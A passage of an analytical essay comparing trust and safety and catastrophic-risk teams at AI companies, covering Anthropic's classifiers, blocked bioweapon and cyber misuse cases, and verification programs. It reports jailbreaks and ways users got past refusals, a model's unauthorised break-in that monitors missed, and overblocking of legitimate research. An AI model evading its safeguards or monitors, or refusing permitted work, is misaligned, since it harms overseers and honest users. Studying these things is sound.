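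It is harder to say whether outsiders can trust the estimates. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports but observed that they still rely largely on the company's account of itself. It also worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this hasn't solved the problem for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had let third parties examine a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no such examination for these risks, where its evidence was largely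 subjective.

### Constitutional classifiers

The most important ASL-3 protection is a type of classifier that Anthropic's researchers introduced in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks what the user types and another that checks what the model writes. The second updates its score with each word fragment the model produces, so it can stop an answer partway through.

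Anthropic trains these classifiers from a document called a constitution, which sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly harmless, and possibly acceptable but close to dangerous. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each group, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Few people ask for help with a biological weapon, so there are far fewer real examples to learn from than the millions of spam messages available to a spam filter. The method also makes the rules easier to change, because the company can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

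The borderline examples mark where the prohibition ends, as exceptions did in Facebook's rulebook. A classifier trained only on weapons requests and cake recipes might learn to block any mention of a virus, so its training data must also include examples such as a student asking how vaccines work.

Whether a company can run such a system on every conversation depends on how many honest requests it refuses and how much extra computing it uses. In the 2025 paper, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic that the model refused, and 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for the latest version. On 10 million requests, that would be 5,000 extra refusals, compared with 38,000 at the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them would be mistakes, since real weapons requests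 are so rare.

The amounts of computing required are harder to compare. Perez and Sharma report a 40-fold reduction, but they measured it against a more computationally demanding design of their own, not the 2025 system, so dividing that system's 23.7 per cent by 40 would give a meaningless figure. Most of the saving comes from using a classifier that needs little computation to screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier. Platforms use the same arrangement with human reviewers, where front-line moderators pass hard cases to specialists. Some of the first-stage classifiers are probes, which need little extra computation because they perform simple calculations on numbers the model has already produced internally.

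The newer system also evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, as a trust and safety investigator would, while the old one examined answers in isolation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would have given. That is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, but it is weaker than it may sound because an attack that succeeded on several of the questions would not have counted. Anthropic's bug bounty and other tests had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks against the first system, and the company says it was able to fix them.

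### A research team beside the enforcement team

After releasing the first constitutional classifiers, Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team in 2025. The team researched jailbreak resistance, automated testing, and ways to monitor models for misuse and misalignment. Mrinank Sharma led it at the start, with nine other named members.

Anthropic wanted the researchers to work closely with the larger Safeguards organisation. The researchers could quickly find out whether their ideas worked on real traffic, and the staff who dealt with misuse could benefit from the research. OpenAI's earlier trouble with academic test sets suggests that working this closely was useful. The researchers' remit was also wider than that of a social network's abuse researchers, who had no reason to ask whether the service itself was pursuing its own aims.

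### Blocking almost all of biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked nearly every biology question because it was unsure where the danger began. The model had outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests suggested that it could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. The software passed blocked questions to a weaker Claude model, which answered them instead.

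Anthropic admitted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had expected the original safeguards to frustrate honest users. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, including from people who had no interest in biology. Staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In testing, about 85 per cent fewer biology questions went to the weaker model.

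The size of the fall implies that most of the original blocks were on questions Anthropic later decided it could safely allow, such as what a blood test result means. Anthropic had planned for this and described the extra blocking as a safety margin. But a margin that wide is tolerable only if the company narrows it quickly, and Anthropic took about two months to do so.

Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which Anthropic concedes makes Fable unusable for professional biology research. A better classifier may not be able to fix this, because the same work can help or harm people. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the germ that causes the disease, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying the part of a snake's venom that makes its victims' blood pressure collapse. Anthropic has created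 a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved researchers more permissive safeguards for such work.

### The scientists Anthropic banned

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report describing five cases in which biologists had used Claude for work that could support a weapons programme. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously described such evidence from its own service. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

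The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and it can help with vaccines. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude and hid their locations. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model.

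In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over a period of weeks about a dangerous strain of bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two older, weaker models. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. If that is right, the classifiers limited the damage before any investigator knew about the researcher.

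The other three cases either got past the classifiers or were not the kind they were designed to catch. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application, in about an hour, on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Claude helped because the application was about weakening a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it did not cover new toxins designed by professionals. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

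Anthropic banned the accounts, and in the chikungunya case it also warned other AI companies and government authorities. At least two of the bans, in the toxin cases, were based on its rules about where people may use Claude. Such rules are easy to enforce because a company can prove that a biologist is in an unsupported country even when it can't prove the biologist's purpose. But they don't depend on how dangerous the work is, so a scientist doing identical work in a supported country would not have broken them.

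The evidence about intent is weak, and Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. People in unsupported countries have to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose, so doing so is weak evidence of harmful intent. Vague progress reports could be meant to hide weapons work or to keep a discovery from rivals. The military institute is better evidence, although armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

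News coverage was sometimes less careful about this. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "potential plots" by scientists, though the article also reported that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* more cautiously described research that could aid weapons development.

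Even perfect knowledge of a scientist's intentions might not show whether their work is dangerous. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An investigator who read their conversations would have found sincere people with respectable aims. Trust and safety investigators usually ask whether a customer is acting in bad faith, but an honest customer may work for a dangerous employer.

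Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot both help honest specialists and stop dishonest ones, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is to approve users first. The five cases support the claim about classifiers better than the claim about approval. All the scientists seem to have been genuine, and some had credible institutions behind them, so an identity check would have confirmed who they were. Approval helps only if it also covers the institution and the project, and if someone keeps checking what the approved person does.

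### Security work that looks like an attack

Dual-use requests are even more common in cybersecurity, where defenders spend much of their time doing what attackers do. To learn whether a flaw matters, defenders often write a proof of concept, a small program that shows somebody could exploit it, and an attacker could start from the same program.

In April 2026, Anthropic responded by withholding its best hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and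 Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access.

Anthropic then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with classifiers that sent risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic says this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the classifiers would catch some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

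Security researchers soon complained. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that ordinary terms in defensive work, such as "impact analysis" and the standard catalogue numbers for known flaws, often triggered the switch, so professionals were losing the stronger model when they most needed it. The practitioner also called the 5 per cent a false-positive rate, which seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's figure covers all switches, including correct ones.

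The complaint and Anthropic's figure could still both be correct. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions involve security work, all 20 could trigger the switch and the total would still be only 2 per cent. An average over all customers is a poor guide to the rate for the group that the classifier affects most. Anthropic would answer its critics better by publishing the rate for verified security professionals.

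Experts can also disagree about whether an answer should have been blocked. In June 2026 Amazon found what it regarded as a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work and had nothing to do with mass exploitation. Both descriptions could be accurate. Fable failed if Anthropic's rule is that it should not write such programs for unverified users, but if the rule is that it should not help attackers, nobody can tell from the program alone whether it failed.

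### Deciding whom to trust

AI companies can avoid this difficulty by approving customers individually, a practice they have returned to after OpenAI dropped general vetting in 2021. Anthropic gave its early exemptions under ASL-3 to organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It could then turn off some classifiers for them, monitor what they did, and turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

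For security work, this has grown into the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it changed on 6 October 2026 from one level of access to three, open to paying customers who apply. Approved teams get weaker blocking on the Opus and Sonnet models and access to Mythos, which is still only for vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval covers work with a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a flaw to test it. Some requests remain blocked for everyone, and Cycode, a security company in the program, gives ransomware and mass data theft as examples.

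Customers who want this access give up some privacy. Anthropic required members of the program to let it keep their data, even if they normally had an agreement that it would store nothing, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, from July. It keeps all business customers' data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported. An investigator can't connect a week of suspicious requests if the company deletes each one immediately, and the platform in the chikungunya case had used a service without data retention to hide its content. But the stored data is worth stealing, because a security team's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in its employer's systems.

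Individuals may have to show identification too. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic asks for a passport or driving licence and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features, and that it uses Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI. These checks make it harder for a banned person to come back under a new name, but they don't show what a verified user intends to do.

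OpenAI has a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026 it was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). The article objects that private companies now decide who gets the best tools for defending computers. Justin Beals, who runs the compliance company Strike Graph, supported a controlled release but criticised how little the companies revealed about it.

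This objection has some force. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a large bank is better placed to do that than the volunteer who maintains a program the bank depends on. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced that the model would also work inside security products, where customers can use its findings without controlling it directly, and that $35 million would go towards securing open-source software. Still, a rejected applicant is denied something more valuable than a social media account, and the companies have said little about how to appeal a rejection.

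### Why one miss matters more than in spam

A trust and safety team can miss a lot of spam and still do its job well. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly blocking an honest user costs that user $10 in lost time, and that a scam costs its victim $1,000. Blocking a request is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that it is part of a scam. If the request could instead be part of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, blocking it is worthwhile if the chance is more than 1 in a billion.

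A classifier that blocks almost all of biology rests on roughly this reasoning, which has two weaknesses. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-billion chance from the text of a question, so the company is choosing its safety margin by judgment. A wrongful refusal can also cost far more than $10 if it delays a vaccine or leaves a hospital's software unrepaired for another week. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that cyber safeguards are difficult to make both strong and precise enough, and added that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet done so.

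When a new scam gets past a spam team's filter, victims complain and the team adjusts the filter the next day. A company can't wait for a biological attack to reveal a gap in its classifier, so it pays people to look for gaps in advance. Prevalence, trust and safety teams' preferred measure, is also of little help, because a month with no detected weapons requests could mean that nobody tried or that somebody succeeded unnoticed.

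Banning a spammer works because the harm comes a little at a time and stops when the account is closed. Against a more dangerous user, a ban's effectiveness depends partly on how quickly the user can do harm. Making a biological weapon takes a long time and many conversations, which gives investigators a chance to notice. Computer break-ins can be much faster. In one criminal case in its September report, Anthropic found that an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Thorough checks run after a conversation ends are more accurate than live ones, but they may not lead to a ban within three hours.

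A ban also can't take back what the user has already learned or built. The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built its own simulation tools, which run without Claude.

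The chikungunya platform returned within days of its ban, and within weeks its operator was using new subscriptions under different identities. Anthropic is still banning the accounts it finds.

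## Where do trust and safety and catastrophic-risk teams clash?

Abuse investigators and catastrophic-risk staff work together on biological weapons, but that doesn't settle how much money and attention each group should get. Trust and safety staff tend to emphasise fraud, harassment and self-harm, which hurt users every day, while people focused on catastrophic risk emphasise events that have never happened but could kill millions.

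Most of the published argument comes from outside the AI companies, so it is better evidence of how the two groups think than of how they treat each other at work. The internal disputes that became public were between staff and management, not between safety teams. They concerned the Tumbler Ridge account at OpenAI and the transfer of an AI responsibility team at Google.

### Do the groups talk to each other?

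David Sullivan runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which publishes best practices for technology companies. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, the host asks what Sullivan would tell Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sullivan says Altman probably has three groups working on harm. One thinks about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Another works on "responsible AI", a field that grew out of concern about bias and accountability when software makes decisions about people. The third is trust and safety. The groups have different training and report to different managers, and Sullivan doesn't think they talk to each other enough or get enough attention when a company sets its policies.

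Sullivan also suspects that AI companies neglect monitoring and enforcement because they are so keen to avoid the platforms' mistakes that they expect to get everything right from the start. This doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic well, since both were already banning accounts and publishing investigations. The claim about communication is harder to check, since Sullivan was guessing about a company he doesn't work for and gave no example of a decision that went wrong because the groups hadn't spoken. OpenAI does split its trust and safety work between departments, but people in different departments can still talk to each other.

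*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a meeting of more than 45 experts in San Francisco, and its co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. It found that trust and safety and responsible AI still use different terms and different lists of harms, and that organisational and educational barriers keep them from sharing tools. These findings are little evidence about catastrophic-risk teams, though. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* also calls the two fields siloed, but reports that practitioners cooperate closely at the working level. It points to the many AI sessions at TrustCon, the main trust and safety conference, though attending the same conference doesn't give people a say in their colleagues' decisions.

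*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on experience in both communities. Vykhrest worked on digital safety at TikTok before joining the French Center for AI Safety as a research fellow. The techlash was the public backlash against technology companies that peaked around 2018. In the years before it, platforms had tuned their feeds to keep people engaged without asking experts how this might affect teenagers or people drawn to extremism. Terrorist material from ISIS circulated for years before the companies set up a formal way to share the signatures of known images and videos. Governments then reacted with blunt laws, such as Germany's NetzDG, which targeted illegal speech online.

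Vykhrest thinks AI developers could avoid much of this by learning from people who lived through it, and that they have less time, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Vykhrest advises companies to put specialists such as child development experts on product design teams, not just bring them in for testing. Companies should also build protections in early, publish their failures, and prepare to detect harms they didn't foresee. They should involve the people a product is most likely to harm, and pay them for their expertise.

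Most of this is sensible, and some developers already do parts of it. Vykhrest credits Anthropic and OpenAI with including subject experts in their safety teams, and concedes that advanced models raise new technical problems that platforms never solved. A child development expert can improve a companion chatbot, but it is less clear how fifteen years of moderating videos would help with a model that mistakes a real company for a test target and breaks into it.

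Research on AI safety and AI ethics offers a parallel. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used keywords to sort researchers into a safety camp, an ethics camp and a mixed group. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within a camp.

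The study doesn't measure trust and safety teams, whose staff mostly write rules and investigate accounts rather than publish at machine learning conferences. Even among researchers, the divide may be less stark than it looks from the headline figure, because 51 per cent of those with two or more papers fell into the mixed group. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, and concluded that contact between them depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the general shape of research networks, in which a few people write papers with many others.

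### Frequent harm and rare disaster

Those who put frequent harm first argue that its victims already exist. Roytburg and Miller call one version of this the "distraction argument", which holds that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harm that people, often those with little power, are suffering now. Those who put disasters first reply that even a very unlikely disaster would outweigh many ordinary crimes if it were large enough.

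A calculation with invented figures shows what the two teams disagree about. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to commit 10,000 frauds a year, each costing the victim $1,000, for a total of $10 million a year. Suppose the chatbot also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Multiplying the cost by the chance gives an expected cost of $100 million a year, ten times the cost of the fraud.

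If the chance of the disaster is 1 in a million, its expected cost is $1 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the fraud. The two costs are equal at 1 in 100,000. Two people could agree on how much harm the fraud does and how bad the disaster would be, and still rank the problems in opposite orders because one thinks the disaster is a hundred times as likely.

Even with the right ranking, a company wouldn't know where to put its next employee, because that depends on how much the employee could achieve. Suppose one more person on the fraud team would prevent a fifth of the frauds, saving $2 million a year. One more person on the catastrophe team would reduce the chance of the disaster by 1 per cent, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000, saving an expected $1 million a year. The fraud team should get the new employee, although the disaster has ten times the expected cost. To change that decision,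 the catastrophe team would have to show that a new employee could cut the risk by more than 2 per cent, and that reduction is at least as hard to measure as the risk itself.

Some people object to letting tiny probabilities guide decisions at all, since anybody could then win an argument by imagining a bigger disaster. Philosophers call such reasoning Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered one such objection in a forum comment by arguing that people would not normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if it paid out more than it took in. He added that people also vote and campaign for policies that might slightly reduce the chance of nuclear war.

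This is a good answer for a probability of 1 in 10,000, about the size of risk that ordinary insurance covers, but it doesn't help when the probability is unknown. Unlike a lottery player, who can look up the odds, the person deciding between the fraud team and the catastrophe team has to choose between estimates that differ a hundredfold.

Expected cost also treats 10,000 separate losses of $1,000 as equal to one loss of $10 million, although a pensioner who loses $1,000 may be unable to pay the rent. And it gives no extra weight to a loss from which nobody could recover, although the impossibility of recovery is the main reason some people care about extinction more than any dollar amount could express.

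### Observed abuse and forecasts

Experience would give neither side much reason to change its estimate, because fifty years without the disaster are almost equally likely under both. The chance of fifty such years is about 99.5 per cent if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, and 99.995 per cent if it is 1 in a million.

Fraud is much easier to measure because it leaves thousands of cases to count. The count will miss some victims, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

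Forecasters can try to estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps. For a biological attack, somebody has to attempt it, get past the company's safeguards, receive help that makes a real difference, and then succeed. If the estimates for these four steps are all three times too high, or all three times too low, the final answer will be wrong by a factor of 81. The invented fraud and disaster are equally important when the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, so an error that large could make either one far more important than the other. A forecaster can therefore be fairly careful at every step and still not know which problem is bigger.

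Tests improve some of these estimates more than others. Stein-Perlman (2025) reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to acknowledge that their strongest models might substantially help extremists to make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman also reported that leading models beat almost all expert virologists on a test with questions about the experts' own specialities. This is good evidence that a model knows enough to help, but the test doesn't measure how many people would try or whether they could do the laboratory work.

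Trust and safety staff reasonably complain that forecasts can lead a company to prepare for the wrong problem. OpenAI, for example, prepared mainly for influence operations but ran into medical spam, which would have surprised it less if it had watched real users.

But records of past abuse also have a gap, because they can't include crimes that earlier models were too weak to help with. A company that relied only on its abuse reports in 2024 would have found no evidence of a model discovering thousands of serious software flaws, because no model could do that yet. Companies most need forecasts just after a model's abilities have jumped, when past records are least informative.

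Teams can also use each kind of evidence to correct the other. Anthropic built its biology classifiers because of a forecast, and the classifiers led investigators to real cases, such as the chikungunya grant application. But the scientists' intentions remained unclear, so even reading a case in full may only slightly improve the estimate of how likely a disaster is.

### Products and models

Catastrophic-risk teams usually test a model, while trust and safety teams usually think about a product, such as an app with particular users and settings. Sullivan calls the constant talk about models a distraction, because people only use products. The World Economic Forum similarly argues that the debate has focused on whether general-purpose models are safe and overlooked the people who use chatbots every day.

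Some harms come almost entirely from the product. Search engines have archived people's conversations with chatbots, and no test of a model's answers would have revealed that risk. François and colleagues mention that speech-to-text tools doctors use to record consultations have invented medical treatments and inserted racial commentary. An invented sentence is a nuisance in a podcast transcript, but in a patient's records it can lead to the wrong treatment. A company can't judge how serious the fault is without knowing where the model will be used.

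Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, disagreed with Sullivan in the same conversation. He pointed to research suggesting that when developers use further training to suppress a model's ability, the ability often remains and someone can restore it. He would rather fix some problems earlier, including flattery. Developers train models on the answers people say they prefer, and people tend to prefer praise, so the habit can turn up in every product built on the model. Iyer added that a person who kept getting questions about bombs would become alarmed and tell someone, and that developers should build more of this caution into their models.

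Sullivan and Iyer both come from trust and safety, so this disagreement isn't simply between the professions. The better approach depends on the harm. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous even in a homework helper or a customer service bot, so it makes sense to test and restrict the model itself. But whether a companion app should let a 12-year-old talk to it at three in the morning is a question about the product.

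The division of labour in the industry makes this harder. Vykhrest points out that a few developers make general-purpose models and many other companies build products on them. A toy company that puts a chatbot in a doll can decide who may use it and for how long, but usually only the model's developer can retrain the model, and the developer may not know it is being used in a doll.

### Before release and after it

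Trust and safety developed by correcting mistakes. Platforms released a feature, watched how people abused it and changed the rules. A good argument for this approach is that nobody can list every abuse in advance, and protections designed without evidence may have little effect. OpenAI, for example, learned only by watching its customers that its early limits on text length did little.

The argument for prevention is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A developer can't get back every copy of a model's weights after publishing them, and closing an account doesn't undo what the user has already built, as the Yemeni rocket case showed.

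The professions' views also overlap on when to build in safety. Vykhrest argues from the platforms' experience that adding it after release costs far more and works less well than designing it in, which is close to what catastrophic-risk teams believe. The article gives no figures for this, and OpenAI's text limits show that a protection present from the beginning can also fail.

An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues for being ready to correct mistakes in the most worrying case, when a model turns out to be misaligned. It compares this to the bumpers on a bowling lane, which send a badly aimed ball back towards the pins. Developers would build many largely independent ways of catching early signs of misalignment, including examining a model's internal workings, testing it for bad behaviour and monitoring it soon after release. The essay argues that this could almost entirely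 remove the risk of unknowingly putting misaligned models of roughly human-expert ability where they could do severe harm, even without further breakthroughs.

How much extra checks help depends on whether they fail independently. If three checks each miss one problem in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one problem in a thousand will get past all three. If they tend to miss the same problems, nearly one in ten may get through. Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they relied on the model's reasoning, so adding more monitors of that kind would probably not have helped.

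Most people on trust and safety and catastrophic-risk teams accept the need for both prevention and correction. They disagree about which harms leave enough time to notice a mistake and fix it. A fraud investigator will have seen hundreds of cases where there was enough time, while a person who studies pandemics will be thinking of one where there might not be.

### An argument under a job advertisement

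The dispute about misuse and misalignment came up directly in 2025, when Orr, the new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised for staff on the forum LessWrong in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (Orr, 2025). Orr wanted machine learning engineers and researchers to build the classifiers that check conversations with Claude Opus for dangerous content. Orr described the work as technically hard, because legitimate security work looks so much like an attack, and did not require previous experience in safety.

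Dave Orr, whom Anthropic put in charge of the team it used to call Trust & Safety, came from AI engineering rather than a platform's moderation department. Orr's forum profile mentions earlier safety work at Google DeepMind. Stanford Law School's *David Orr*, apparently about the same person, gives the title at DeepMind as director of engineering for AI safety and alignment, and describes a career in search, start-ups and teaching computers to understand language.

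One critic replied that most people who could do this job could do something better. Preventing misuse through Anthropic's own service, the critic argued, would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would. The critic gave several reasons:

- Misuse is a smaller danger than misalignment.
- Developers are much closer to solving misuse through their own services, or to solving it cheaply.
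- A service's safeguards can't stop someone who runs an openly available model, which the critic put at 6 to 12 months behind the best, or a stolen one.
- Most of the risk from misuse comes from other companies' models, and protections at Anthropic probably won't spread to them, whereas research on misalignment might help several companies.

Orr agreed completely that alignment work was very important, but disputed the claim that Anthropic's protections wouldn't help elsewhere. Companies can push each other to improve, and what Anthropic did had influenced Orr's own decisions at Google DeepMind. Somebody asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing the research behind its safeguards, since that would help other companies adopt them. Orr said it certainly planned to.

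Another commenter thought the main case for working on safeguards was that the methods might transfer to misalignment, and that the work might also help with the politics of getting protections adopted. The commenter found substantial transfer plausible, especially for someone who deliberately aimed for it, but thought people mainly concerned about misalignment should normally choose Anthropic's alignment science team unless they were unusually well suited to safeguards work or had a particularly promising safeguards project.

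The critic was giving career advice, not saying what Anthropic should do. A company can need a team to block weapons requests even if a particular researcher would do more good elsewhere. It also has strong commercial reasons to keep its product from helping terrorists, so it would probably pay for such a team anyway.

Stein-Perlman, who keeps a public scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, made a similar case under his own name that August. He argued that misuse through a company's service is a relatively small problem, partly because people will notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic. In the worst case, companies could then stop offering their models widely. Such early warning is plausible for hacking, where smaller attacks are likely to come first. It is riskier to assume for biology, because a successful attack could be the first clear warning.

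Later events partly supported each side. The platform in the chikungunya case could turn to a competitor's model when Claude refused, which is the weakness the critic described. Anthropic's classifiers improved, which fits the claim that developers were on their way to solving misuse, but the company said safeguards for cybersecurity still fell short.

The best evidence that defences against misuse by customers also work against misbehaving models is that Anthropic's classifiers for customer hacking would have blocked the break-ins by its own models. This transfer is limited, because the models were doing what a criminal would do. A classifier that recognises hacking won't necessarily detect a model giving deliberately bad research advice.

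Orr's evidence about influence is one person's recollection, though Orr was in a good position to know. Whatever the reason, several companies were using classifiers by the time Stein-Perlman wrote about them. Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans and fairly good evidence, while Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its classifiers.

Nobody in the exchange mentioned spam, harassment or fraud against customers. The critic, the other commenter and Orr all wanted to prevent catastrophe, but they disagreed about which route to it mattered most. The people in the dispute therefore mostly shared the catastrophic-risk teams' concerns, even though the advertisement came from the team that grew out of trust and safety.

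### The quarrel over the word "safety"

For most of the 2010s, according to Albergotti, a small group used "AI safety" as an informal name for catastrophic risks. People who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields. After ChatGPT's release, the term spread to nearly everything that could go wrong with AI. The American government's AI Safety Institute, for example, covered issues ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills.

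Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that preventing this is a different project from making sure banks' software grants loans fairly, and that the two need different names. He also guessed that people who study bias were trying to stop work on preventing extinction by broadening every term used for it. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, suggested that people just say what they are worried about, such as deepfakes.

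Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and critic of content moderation, thought the confusion was deliberate. He argued that it let people who wanted chatbots to produce more diverse pictures present a political preference as protection against disaster. A person who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI feared that conservatives might come to dismiss both content moderation and the prevention of biological weapons as "woke AI" if the two shared a name.

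Yudkowsky and Solana guessed at other people's motives and offered little evidence. The political risk is more credible, since content moderation was already a partisan issue before chatbots arrived. A senator who thinks a "safety team" exists to censor jokes may not vote to give it more power over dangerous biology.

Alondra Nelson thought the narrow meaning of "safety" was the new one. In her view, the British government had tried in 2023 to restrict the term to technical problems with future systems, while the American vice president, speaking around the same time, used it for young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Nelson pointed out that these concerns had some support in both American parties. Apart from the surveillance of workers, they are also close to what a trust and safety team deals with on an ordinary day.

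Both histories can be right, because they describe different people. Those who feared extinction used "AI safety" in one sense, while platform staff had used "safety" in another since eBay's programme of 1999. Neither group had to consider the other's meaning until AI companies hired from both.

Albergotti compares the broad meaning of "safety" to asking America's workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Governments can give such duties to separate agencies, but an AI company can't always divide its work so cleanly, because one conversation may involve both a suicidal teenager and a planned attack on a school. Separate names would still make some things clearer to outsiders. When a company announces that it is spending more on safety, they may not be able to tell whether the money will pay for fraud investigators or for tests of whether a model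 would resist being shut down.

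## How much influence do trust and safety staff have?

Trust and safety staff at AI companies can change a product before its release, at least when the people building it agree with them. There is much less evidence that they can stop a launch their managers want.

OpenAI's product policy staff agree on remedies with the people building a product before it launches, and Anthropic's Safeguards team added spam controls to the company's computer-use tool before release. Staff have less influence when they are cleaning up after a launch, as Google's were when the company put them on call for Gemini's images. The teams mostly work by persuasion, though, and others make the final decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the police, but senior managers decided against it.

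The known cases are probably a skewed sample. Companies publicise the risks their teams caught, while employees are more likely to tell reporters about arguments they lost. If a team got a launch postponed by a month, outsiders might never hear of it.

### What staff told interviewers

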